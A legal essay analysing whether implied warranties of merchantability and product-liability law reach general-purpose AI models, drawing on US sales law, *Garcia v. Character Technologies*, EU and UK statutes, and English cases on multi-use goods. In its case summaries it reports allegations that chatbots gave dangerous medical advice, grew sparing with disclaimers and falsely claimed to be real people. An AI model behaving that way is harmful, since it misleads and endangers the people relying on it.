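# What baseline of fitness can reasonably be demanded of general-purpose AI models

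## Implied warranties and general-purpose models

An implied warranty is a promise about quality that the law reads into a sale even though the seller never made it. The most important one in the United States is the warranty of merchantability, which requires a merchant's goods to be fit for the ordinary purposes of goods of that kind. It comes from section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the UCC, which covers the sale of goods. The warranty is easy to apply to goods with one obvious use, such as kettles and ladders. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no single use, so it is unclear what the warranty would require of them.

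Suppose a woman pays a monthly subscription for a general-purpose AI assistant. She has it draft a letter to her landlord, asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes, and asks how much of a painkiller she can safely give a child who weighs 15 kilograms. One of the three responses is wrong, and she acts on it. A bad letter may embarrass her, a wrong tax answer may lead to a penalty, and a wrong dose may put the child in hospital. The question is what the provider, meaning the company that develops and supplies the model, owed her when it had promised her nothing about letters, taxes or medicine.

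Disputes of this kind have reached the courts. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters began in June 2024 by asking ChatGPT about geography, politics and the Bible. By October he was asking why his thigh went numb, and the answer included a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. From February 2025 he discussed his own test results with it, and the complaint alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. That summer ChatGPT recommended that he stay in his recliner and treat his dizzy spells as not yet serious. On July 13 blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI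 claims*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and the harms they allege include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### What the provider supplies

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks and that its provider supplies without limiting it to one of them. The EU AI Act uses a similar definition. Its *Recital 97* bases the definition on generality and the capability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and its *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a working test that combines two signs: training that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. Neither sign is conclusive, because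 a model above the threshold may lack generality and a smaller one may have it. The word "competently" is relevant to sales law, since a product that meets this description should already do many things passably well. However, the Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act and do not bind American courts.

A language model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next fragment, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If fragment *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all candidates *j*.

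Suppose a model answering the painkiller question has only two candidates left for the dose, "5" with a score of 2 and "10" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 it produces "5" about 73% of the time and "10" about 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split is roughly 88 to 12. Two parents can therefore type the same question and receive different doses. A lower temperature makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the wrong dose has the higher score, the model gives it more often. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) also cites research in which redundant words in a prompt significantly degraded the output. One wrong answer is thus weak evidence about a model's quality, whereas one failure to boil is strong evidence about a kettle's.

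The first round of training, on a very large body of data, gives a model its general abilities. Later rounds shape how it behaves. Developers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the model is trained towards the kind they preferred. A deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product or service, can then add standing instructions, connect the model to the business's documents, or train it again. The same model may sell shoes in one product and summarise patient notes in another. Hacker and Holweg conclude that every output is a joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model. They suggest keeping an unmodified base version, so that testers can put the same question to both versions and see where a fault came from.

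Supply takes three main forms:

- In an app, the subscriber deals directly with the provider, which can change the model at any time.
- Through a programming interface, a deployer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers, and the person who reads the answer may have a contract only with the deployer.
- With downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the recipient runs a private copy that the provider can no longer correct or withdraw.

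The EU AI Act covers providers whether or not they charge, but a sales warranty requires a sale, which makes it hard to apply to free apps and free model weights. Whether a model counts as goods is a separate problem.

### What merchantability requires

Buyers do not negotiate over every quality they care about, such as the freshness of a grocer's milk. According to the UCC's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with the section, buyers take merchantability so much for granted that excluding it risks surprising them. A seller may still exclude the warranty with a disclaimer if it takes special precautions. In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, Fortnow and Kim found an "as is" clause in OpenAI's terms in August 2023. The warranty binds only merchants who deal in the kind of goods sold. Someone who sells a single used laptop does not give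 it, although under the comments that person should still disclose any serious hidden defects they know about.

Under the official text, merchantable goods "must be at least such as" meet six requirements. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-314* has the same six with two words of that phrase in a different order. In plain terms, the goods must:

- (a) pass without objection in the trade under the description in the contract;
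- (b) be of fair average quality, if they are interchangeable goods such as grain;
- (c) be fit for the ordinary purposes for which people use such goods;
- (d) be of even kind, quality and quantity, within the variations that the agreement allows;
- (e) have whatever container, packaging and labelling the agreement may require;
- (f) match any promises or statements of fact on the container or label.

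For a model, (a), (c) and (f) matter most. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, but a court would probably treat erratic answers as a question of fitness rather than of evenness under (d), because (d) fits shipments better and two copies of the same weights are identical.

To pass without objection in the trade, goods must be comparable to what is generally acceptable in that line of business. Where the intended quality is in doubt, the drafters' comments recommend looking at the price. An assistant would be compared with other providers' assistants, and a subscriber to the most expensive tier could expect more than a subscriber to the cheapest. A drawback of this standard is that if every model on the market occasionally invents a court case, another model that does so at a similar rate may well pass.

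The drafters treat fitness for ordinary purposes as fundamental, and food disputes show how much depends on how a court frames it. The Lumen Learning textbook describes two approaches to a cherry pit in ice cream or a piece of shell in clam chowder. Under the first, courts consider whether the object is natural to the food. Under the second, which they use more often, they consider what the consumer could reasonably expect. Hallucination, false content that a model presents as fact, is natural to language models much as bones are natural to fish, so the first approach would favour providers. Under the second, the answer could differ between a drafted letter and a drug dose, because a sensible user tolerates different things in each.

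The label requirement applies whenever a label states facts, even if the contract never called for a label. An assistant delivered over the internet has no packaging, so the nearest equivalents are its app store listing, its sign-up page and the provider's published documentation. Bernard and Hendrix describe state suits that challenge, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Those suits rest on other laws, but an age rating is about the closest thing software has to a label.

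The drafters also left the list open by writing "at least", so further attributes of merchantability can come from case law or from usage of trade, which is a practice so regular in a trade that a party may expect others to follow it. Under subsection (3), usage of trade can also create separate implied warranties. In the drafters' example, the seller of a pedigreed dog must give the buyer its pedigree papers even if the seller never mentioned them.

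A buyer must prove that the seller broke the warranty and that the breach caused the loss. The seller has a defence if it shows that something that happened after delivery caused the loss. If a deployer has customised the model, the base-version test that Hacker and Holweg propose would supply this evidence for one side or the other.

### Warranty, tort and regulation

The subscriber could look for a remedy in four places.

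| Source of the duty | Who sets the standard | Who may sue | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express promise | The seller, by what it states | The buyer | The value missing from what the seller delivered, and losses that follow from the breach |
| Implied warranty | Sales law, with the trade and ordinary use as guides | The buyer, and in many states some other people whom the goods injure | The same |
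| Tort liability for defective products | Courts and, in some states, statutes | Anyone whom the defect injures | Bodily injury and damage to other property; seldom purely financial loss |
| Regulation | Legislatures and agencies | Mainly public authorities; consumers where a statute lets them | Fines, court orders, repayment and sometimes damages |

An express promise needs no formal words. A factual statement, a description or a sample is enough if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, and Fortnow and Kim note that advertisements can qualify. Mere praise is not enough. Lumen Learning contrasts a seller who called a used car "mechanically perfect" with one who said a bull calf would "put the buyer on the map". The car broke down and the calf turned out to be sterile, but only the car's seller had given a warranty. Specific, measurable statements are therefore riskier for a seller. Calling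 an AI assistant brilliant is like praising the calf, while advertising a stated accuracy on tax questions is closer to the claim about the car. Measurable claims can also create liability risk under advertising law. Justia's *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* records that a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed only part of a suit against Anthropic, the provider of Claude, on November 6, 2026. The plaintiffs object to how the company marketed the amount of usage in its top-tier subscriptions, and Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes the judge's finding that the advertising was "plausibly misleading".

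If the seller promised nothing, the buyer's only remaining contract claim is for breach of an implied warranty, and that claim has procedural limits. The buyer must show a sale of goods, notify the seller within a reasonable time of accepting them, and sue within four years of delivery, even if the defect came to light later. Traditionally, the buyer also needed privity, a direct contract with the defendant. A person who uses a model inside a deployer's product often has no contract with the model's provider.

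Tort law avoids several of these limits. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* traces strict products liability to a "tort warranty" against malfunctions that frustrate consumer expectations, which applies regardless of privity, notice or disclaimers. Tort liability and the implied warranty of merchantability therefore have some common origins, but they differ in the losses they cover. In tort, a product may be defective because it departs from its design, its design is unreasonable or its warnings are inadequate, but in most states the claimant must have suffered injury or property damage. An injury caused by a wrong dose meets that requirement, while money lost through a wrong tax answer generally does not, so the implied warranty may be the only one of the two that covers a purely financial loss.

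*When the Tool Breaks* (Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that when a legal research tool fabricates material, the failure can support three legal claims: defective design, where a feasible design would fabricate nothing; breach of express warranty, based on marketing claims about reliability; and failure to warn. None of these is an implied warranty claim, which makes sense for a tool that a vendor sells for one task and advertises as reliable at it. The implied warranty matters more when the product is a general-purpose assistant and the vendor said nothing about the task it failed at.

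Regulation mostly creates duties to the public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines if necessary. None of these duties would compensate the subscriber for the tax penalty. American states are meanwhile using their general consumer protection laws. In the eight October suits, states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026), the company replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In an earlier suit, the Florida Attorney General asked for damages on behalf of the state's people and an end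 to the practices in question.

Regulation can also set the standard in a private suit. Winters relies on two California statutes, one against practising medicine without a licence and one against AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke such a statute and the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Winters also sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, seeking repayment and a court order requiring, among other things, comprehensive safety warnings.

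Some scholars doubt that lawsuits brought after harm occurs are the right tool for the most capable models. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that regulation in advance is urgently needed. This objection has less force against an implied warranty, because a seller can breach one without knowing of the fault. It still applies in part, because a developer's own test results can help a buyer prove the breach.

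### Two questions

The demands of an implied warranty on a general-purpose model would depend first on which purposes count as ordinary. The parties in the Winters case already disagree about this. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor, while the complaint cites the hundreds of millions of people who consult it about their health and OpenAI's launch of a dedicated product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. If only everyday writing counts, the subscriber was entitled to competent writing but to no particular standard of advice about the dose, whereas if every use counts, the provider has warranted competence at anything a customer might ask.

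The other question is what behaviour a user may expect whatever she uses the assistant for. Inventing a clause in the lease, a tax rule or a dosing table is the same fault each time, and it seems odd that the subscriber's right to object should depend on whether she was putting the assistant to an ordinary use. She may also expect the assistant to refuse if a stranger asks it for help in poisoning her. Nobody promised her either of these things, but the example of the pedigree papers suggests that the law could come to require them if providers behaved this way so regularly that users were justified in relying on it.

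## Whether a model is goods, a service or digital content

A provider can answer a warranty claim by arguing that no implied warranty existed. Article 2 of the UCC applies to transactions in goods, which it defines as movable things, and it defines a sale as the passing of title from seller to buyer for a price. Someone who uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, receives no movable thing and no title. She gets permission to send requests and read the answers, so she has bought a service and the implied warranty in section 2-314 does not apply. Fortnow and Kim note that the provider's own terms would then probably govern, and such terms are typically one-sided.

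The argument has three premises. American courts have mostly rejected the first, that software is not a movable thing. They tend not to address the second, that a licence is not a sale, and are more receptive to the third, that running software for a customer is a service.

### Packaged software and licences

In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software could be goods. It compared a program on a disk to a lecture printed as a book or an orchestra's performance recorded on a compact disc, reasoning that the lecture and the performance are not goods themselves but become goods in those forms. In *Rottner v. AVG Technologies* (2013), a federal court in Massachusetts treated a computer tune-up program as goods even though it was downloaded rather than sold on a disk.

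Most software is licensed rather than sold. Fortnow and Kim treat this as decisive in principle, because the default rules of commercial law govern a sold product, while the licence agreement governs a licensed one. Courts have been less strict. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company licensed a bidding program whose bug made a bid about $1.95 million too low. Both sides agreed that Article 2 applied to the licence, and the Washington Supreme Court accepted this, although the company still lost because the licence limited its damages. Two years later, in *i.LAN Systems v. NetScout*, a federal judge observed that Article 2 does not technically govern software licences but assumed for the time being that it did. Both cases are weak precedents, since the parties conceded the point in the first and the judge only assumed it in the second, but they show that a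 provider cannot count on the word "licence" alone.

### Hosted models and mixed transactions

Many contracts combine goods with services, and most states apply a predominant-purpose test, which classifies such a contract by its main thrust. Commissioning a portrait is a service even though the customer takes home a canvas, while buying a water heater that someone has to install is still a sale of goods. In the leading case, *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), the court held that a contract to sell and install bowling equipment was a sale of goods.

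The classification can decide the case. In *Milau Associates v. North Avenue Development* (1977), a pipe in a newly installed sprinkler system burst and flooded a warehouse. New York's highest court held that the installation contract was mainly for services, so no warranty of fitness applied. Because the jury had found no negligence, the owners of the damaged stock recovered nothing. With a warranty, they could have argued that the pipe was unfit, however careful the installer had been.

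A subscription to an AI assistant looks like a service under this test. The app on the subscriber's phone is a copy of software, but it is of little use without the model, which stays on the provider's computers. In *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing Group* (2009), the Indiana Supreme Court reached a similar result for a website that a marketing firm had designed and hosted for a client. However, the firm had built that site to order. A general-purpose model is a standard item that millions of people use, and in that respect it is closer to the boxed software in the older cases. There is also no person performing the service. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a California court that described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". That was a tort case, but a subscriber could make the same argument.

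The 2022 amendments to the UCC, which more than half the states have enacted, replace the all-or-nothing approach. They define a hybrid transaction as a single transaction that combines a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of property other than goods. If the goods predominate, Article 2 applies to the transaction, although a court may still apply other law to the parts that do not concern goods. If the goods do not predominate, the provisions of Article 2 that relate primarily to the goods still apply, but those that relate to the transaction as a whole do not.

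Suppose a company sells a smart speaker for $50 with a voice assistant that costs $240 a year. The service probably predominates, so under the old test the buyer could have lost the warranty on the speaker too. Under the amendments, the speaker must still be merchantable. They don't extend that requirement to the assistant, because the new rule separates goods from the rest of the transaction without settling whether software counts as goods.

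A court that classifies a model as a service can still apply the Code by analogy. Fortnow and Kim cite a 1986 Mississippi case, *J.L. Teel Co. v. Houston United Sales*, for the point that courts may look to the Code for guidance. Courts are not required to do so, however, so a subscriber cannot know in advance whether she has a warranty. If the court declines, she usually has only the common-law expectation that a service provider will use reasonable care. This protects her less than a warranty would, because even a carefully developed model produces some wrong answers.

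### The product and the information in it

Even if a model counts as goods, the implied warranty may not cover its output, because courts have separated an object from the information it carries. In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a Florida woman following a cookbook recipe for a tropical plant tasted the raw root and became ill. The book had no warning that the plant was poisonous uncooked. The court held that the bookseller's implied warranty covered the physical properties of the book but not its contents, at least where the seller had no reason to know of the danger. A provider could likewise argue that its model is in working order and that a wrong dose in an answer is only information.

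A calculator that gives a wrong sum may be a better comparison than a cookbook. The cookbook's author wrote the recipe and the bookseller passed it on, whereas a model generates its answer when it runs. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) lends this some support. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product in tort, but it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

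Maryland and Virginia are the only states to have adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, both in 2000. The act covers contracts for online access as well as licences, so hosting a program does not take the transaction outside it. A merchant that licenses a computer program warrants to the end user that it is fit for the ordinary purposes of such programs. Informational content has a weaker warranty, which applies only in a special relationship of reliance and covers only inaccuracies caused by a lack of reasonable care. If a model gave the wrong dose for a medicine, this would raise the question of whether the program or the content was at fault, and the drafters did not have in mind programs that compose their own content.

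### *Garcia* and the meaning of "product" in tort

The best-known American ruling that an AI chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a tort case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. The app was free, but he later upgraded to a $9.99-a-month version. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. In February 2024 he exchanged messages with one of the characters and moments later took his own life. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for product liability and other torts, and under Florida's consumer protection statute.

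The defendants argued that the app was a service. On May 21, 2025 the court allowed most of the case to proceed. It held that Character A.I. was a product only for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Garcia's complaint included both kinds of claim. She objected to design choices, such as making the chatbots imitate human hesitation and insist they were real people, and to what particular characters said about sex and suicide.

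McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, see the ruling as part of a wider shift from service to product. The ruling is weak authority. The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it took Garcia's allegations as true and found no facts. In July 2025 it refused to certify the decision for an early appeal. According to swspeech.pages.dev, the case settled on January 7, 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the point. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that the parties in a similar Colorado case had reported an agreement in principle the day before.

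Courts are also divided on whether social media platforms are products. McWaters and Stubblefield cite one California judge who found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". They also cite a federal judge there who went through the platforms' features and found that some resembled tangible property closely enough to be treated as products. California has since grouped the suits against OpenAI in its courts under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI argues that it is not.

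Even a firm ruling that a chatbot is a product in tort law would not make it goods under Article 2. According to Fortnow and Kim, tort law usually defines products as tangible personal property and "sufficiently analogous items". Article 2's definition of goods does not extend to analogous items, and a sale also requires a price and the passing of title. The two bodies of law have different aims too. Sharkey would classify AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale and because liability pushes developers to test for dangers. Those are good reasons to compensate an injured child, but weaker reasons to compensate a subscriber for a tax penalty, whose complaint about a bad bargain belongs to contract law. At most, a subscriber can use *Garcia* to argue by analogy that if intangibility did not prevent strict liability in tort, it should not prevent a warranty either.

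### Bills that would settle the tort question

Several American bills would classify models by statute. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes Assembly Bill A5607, which covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the businesses that distribute them. Its sponsors introduced it on October 5, 2026, and a committee advanced it on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention. On November 17 it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. To become law, it would need to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature.

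The bill follows *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model text by three advocacy groups. It classifies chatbots as products "for the purposes of product liability actions". A provider would also be liable whenever its chatbot injured a user, however careful the provider had been and whether or not the two had a contract. This wording is stricter than ordinary product liability because it does not mention a defect. It would not create a sales warranty, but the model text preserves all existing claims and remedies.

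In February, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced a closely related bill in Illinois, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). NetChoice (2026), an industry group, testified against it in May, arguing that the bill's core error was treating AI systems as products and that existing fraud and negligence laws are enough.

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would define every AI system as a product and let claimants sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill omits the implied warranty. However, its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a claimant who proved one of the four claims could recover for a tax penalty that ordinary tort law would not cover.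 It would also make terms and conditions unenforceable where they unreasonably limit liability. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act, under which third parties would face fewer obstacles in suing the companies that develop AI.

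### Laws with their own category

Other legal systems have avoided much of this dispute by explicitly covering software in their consumer statutes. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a separate chapter on digital content, which it defines as data produced and supplied in digital form. Consumers who pay for digital content have rights to its quality and fitness similar to those of people who buy goods. A model's answers are plainly data in digital form. It is less clear whether the provider also "supplies" a model that stays on the provider's own computers. If a court decided that the provider supplied only a service, the consumer's main right would be to have it performed with reasonable care and skill.

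EU Directive 2019/770 removes that uncertainty by covering both digital content and digital services. A hosted assistant fits the definition of a digital service well, since the term includes services that let a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. Both categories must meet the same conformity requirements, so a court has little reason to distinguish them. The directive also applies when a consumer provides personal data instead of paying money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law.

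Australia's consumer law includes computer software in its definition of goods. The Federal Court applied this definition in 2016 to Valve, which runs the Steam game store. Valve argued that it provided a service under a subscription licence, but the court held that it supplied software and therefore goods. Because Steam's customers downloaded the games, the ruling does not settle whether software that runs only on the supplier's machines also counts as goods. In China, by contrast, a court in Hangzhou has classed generative AI as a service.

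The EU has also revised its tort rules. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and its recitals explicitly mention AI systems. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to update their own laws. Claimants sue under those national laws, so if a state misses the deadline, the older rules apply there until it acts. In Germany, the federal cabinet approved an implementing bill in December 2025.

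The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Under its recitals, information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. European courts may therefore have to decide whether a harmful answer is a defect in the software or merely content, a question *Garcia* left open.

### Four kinds of user

A free user has the weakest claim in American sales law, because she has paid no price. The Code allows a price "in money or otherwise", so she could argue that her data was the price, but she would still have to show a sale of goods. In Britain the digital content chapter generally requires payment. In the EU she may well have full contractual rights, particularly if the provider trains its models on her personal data. Her position is better in tort everywhere, because a tort claim does not depend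 on a purchase.

For a paying subscriber, the dispute is about what she bought. An American court would probably call it a service, unless it applied Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code by analogy or she lived in Maryland or Virginia. An EU consumer with the same subscription would not have to argue about how to classify it.

A business that uses the programming interface falls outside the British and EU consumer rules. Australia treats some businesses as consumers, for purchases of up to A$100,000, but not when they buy goods to resell. American law can leave a deployer giving its customers a warranty that it does not get from the provider. If a toy company builds a model into a talking bear, the bear is goods, so the company warrants it to the families who buy it, very likely including the way it talks. But the company has bought only a service from the provider, and may have no matching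 warranty to rely on if the model is at fault unless it negotiates an express one. The families might be able to hold the provider directly liable in tort, since the *Garcia* court accepted, at the pleading stage, that Google could be liable as the maker of a component.

Someone who downloads a model's weights comes closest to owning goods, because he has a complete copy and keeps it even if the provider goes out of business. If he paid for it, the packaged-software cases directly support treating it as goods. But he has usually paid nothing, so there is no sale. American sales law therefore fits general-purpose models badly, because few users both pay for a model and receive a copy of it. The EU contract directive generally excludes free and open-source software when the consumer neither pays nor gives up personal data, and the EU liability directive excludes it when the developer supplies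 it outside any commercial activity.

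## Ordinary purpose when goods have many uses

Where an implied warranty applies, the buyer must still show which purposes count as ordinary. Section 2-314 of the UCC requires goods to be fit for their "ordinary purposes" but does not specify whether they must suit all of those purposes or only one. Courts faced this question long before AI, in disputes over animal feed, plastic pails and a roasting pan. Under older English law, goods were acceptable if they suited one of their normal uses. British and Australian law now considers whether goods suit all their common uses. New York's highest court has focused on the use for which the seller marketed the goods.

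### One normal use

In the summer of 1960, large numbers of young turkeys died in Britain of what looked like an unknown disease. The cause was their feed, which contained groundnut extractions from Brazil. A mould on the nuts had produced aflatoxin, a poison nobody then had reason to suspect. A game farm that lost many young pheasants sued the local firm that had mixed its feed. The firm settled for £3,000 and claimed against its suppliers, including Grimsdale, which in turn claimed against its own supplier, Kendall.

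The House of Lords settled the dispute in *Henry Kendall & Sons v. William Lillico & Sons* (1968). One issue was whether Kendall's extractions had been of "merchantable quality", the British counterpart of merchantability. By the time of the trial, the trade had learned that the contaminated extractions were unsuitable for poultry but acceptable as up to 5% of cattle feed. Lord Reid, one of the five judges, concluded that the extractions were merchantable.

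Lord Reid reasoned that merchantable means only commercially saleable under the description in the contract. If sellers commonly sell several qualities under one description, goods of the lowest quality are merchantable. A court has to use some later knowledge, since otherwise no hidden defect could make goods unmerchantable. He thought it artificial to consider the later discovery of the poison but not the later discovery that cattle could eat the feed. He also looked at what buyers did. Britain's largest feed maker bought extractions untested, tested them afterwards, destroyed the most contaminated and put the rest into cattle feed. Other buyers who found the poison asked for rebates but did not press for them when they got none.

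Lord Reid approved Lord Wright's earlier statement of the rule, which legalguide.ie's *Buyer's Remedies* reproduces. Goods of a description that has several ordinary uses are merchantable if they are reasonably capable of any one of those uses.

Kendall still had to pay, because a separate provision of the statute requires goods to suit a particular purpose that the buyer has made known, and Kendall knew that the extractions were going into feed for poultry as well as cattle. That provision was part of the argument for a lenient rule on merchantability, since it seems unreasonable to make the seller guarantee every use if a buyer can protect herself by mentioning her intended use. But people rarely think to mention a use that seems obvious to them.

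Courts applied the same rule to other materials. In *Brown v. Craiks* (1970), the House of Lords held that cloth unfit for dresses was still merchantable because industry could use it. The trade magazine *Building* describes a dispute over steel slag that contractors had used as fill in Rotherham under a 1979 contract. The slag expanded and cracked the concrete slabs above it, but the Court of Appeal found no breach because the slag was still good for building roads.

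The Court of Appeal tested the rule most clearly in *Aswan Engineering v. Lupdine* (1986). In 1980 Aswan, a construction company in Kuwait, bought about 35 tonnes of a waterproofing compound from Lupdine, an English manufacturer. The compound came in plastic pails holding 25 kilograms each, stacked five or six high in shipping containers, so the lid of the lowest pail carried 100 to 125 kilograms. The containers stood in full sunshine on a quay in Kuwait, the temperature inside reached 70°C, and the pails collapsed. Aswan lost all the compound. It won its contract claim against Lupdine, with agreed damages of £118,811.40, but Lupdine had gone into liquidation. The remaining dispute was whether Thurgar Bolle, which had made the pails and sold them to Lupdine, should bear the loss.

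Experts for both sides agreed that pails stacked in this way would have survived at 52°C or below but were bound to fail at 60°C. They also agreed that the pails would have survived even 70°C if wooden battens had separated the rows and carried the weight down to the container floor. Exporters had sent such pails to other parts of the world without trouble. The trial judge held that the pails had to be merchantable as heavy-duty export pails, and that they met this standard because they were very strong and could nearly withstand the heat of the Gulf.

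Lupdine's lawyer conceded that this conclusion would have been correct under the older cases, but argued that Parliament had changed the law in 1973. The new definition required goods to be as fit for "the purpose or purposes" for which people commonly bought them as it was reasonable to expect. The lawyer argued that the word "purposes" extended the seller's duty beyond a single purpose, so if people commonly bought such pails for export to both hot and cool countries, the pails would have to survive in both.

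The Court of Appeal rejected the argument and held that the 1973 definition had not changed the old rule. Read as a whole, the definition required goods to be only as fit as was reasonable to expect in the circumstances, so they did not necessarily have to suit every normal use.

*Aswan* also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on how a court describes a use. The pails were fit for export, but not for export to the Gulf in summer. The one-use rule favours sellers partly because a court that describes the goods' purposes broadly can usually find one for which they are fit.

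### All common uses

A year after *Aswan*, the Law Commission for England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reforms, reconsidered the rule in *Sale and Supply of Goods* (1987). They acknowledged that the House of Lords had recently approved it twice, and they took seriously the argument that a buyer with a particular purpose can simply mention it. But they concluded, "not without doubt on the part of some of us", that the seller should be responsible for speaking up.

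Under their proposal, a buyer could assume that goods were fit for all their common purposes unless something indicated otherwise. A seller who knew the goods were unfit for one of those purposes could exclude it in the description, or make clear that the goods did not suit every common use. The price or other circumstances might also be enough to alert the buyer. A buyer with an uncommon purpose would still have to tell the seller about it.

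Suppose a shop sells a glue that doesn't hold plastic, although people commonly use that kind of glue on both wood and plastic. Under the older rule, a customer who wanted to mend a plastic toy needed to tell the shop. Under the Commissions' rule, the shop should write "wood only" on the tube. This seems more sensible, because the shop can inform every customer with one label, while a customer who knows nothing about glue has no reason to suspect a problem with plastic. However, it is harder on a seller who doesn't know of the limitation, since the warranty applies regardless of fault.

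The Commissions also criticized the 1973 definition for tying quality to what buyers could reasonably expect. In a Scottish case from 1976, *Millars of Falkirk v. Turpie*, a new car had a slight oil leak that would have cost at most about £25 to repair. The court held that the car was merchantable, partly because many new cars had some defects on delivery. The Commissions worried that if manufacturers generally became more careless, buyers would expect less and the legal standard would fall. They therefore proposed a standard based on what a reasonable person would find acceptable. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because what people find acceptable also depends on what they are used to.

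They also wanted fitness for purpose to be only one aspect of quality, alongside appearance, freedom from minor defects, safety and durability. In *Rogers v. Parish* (1987), the Court of Appeal had already interpreted fitness broadly. A car's buyer is entitled to more than safe travel from one place to another. The car must also provide comfort, ease of handling, reliability and pride in its appearance, to a degree that depends on its market. An expensive car may therefore be unfit for ordinary driving in a condition that would be acceptable in a cheap one.

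Hansard's *Sale and supply of goods report* records that the government accepted the proposals. Parliament passed the Sale and Supply of Goods Act in 1994, replacing merchantable quality with "satisfactory quality". The High Court (2009) later applied the new term in a dispute over goods shipped from Antwerp. Goods are satisfactory if they meet the standard a reasonable person would regard as satisfactory, taking account of any description, the price if relevant, and all other relevant circumstances. Under the Act, one aspect of quality is fitness for "all the purposes" for which sellers commonly supply such goods.

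The word "all" reversed the rule in *Kendall* and *Aswan*, but the listed aspects are relevant only "in appropriate cases", and the final test is still whether a reasonable person would consider the goods satisfactory. Scissors that cut paper well but fabric badly might therefore pass if they were cheap but not if they were expensive.

Similar wording appears in several later statutes:

- The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses almost the same words for goods sold to consumers and repeats them for digital content. Both have to be satisfactory, and one aspect of their quality is fitness for all the purposes for which traders usually supply goods or digital content of that kind.
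- The Australian Consumer Law requires goods to be of "acceptable quality". They must be as fit for all the purposes for which suppliers commonly supply such goods as a reasonable consumer, fully aware of their condition and any hidden defects, would regard as acceptable. The nature of the goods, their price, statements on the packaging and anything else the supplier or manufacturer has said about them are all relevant.
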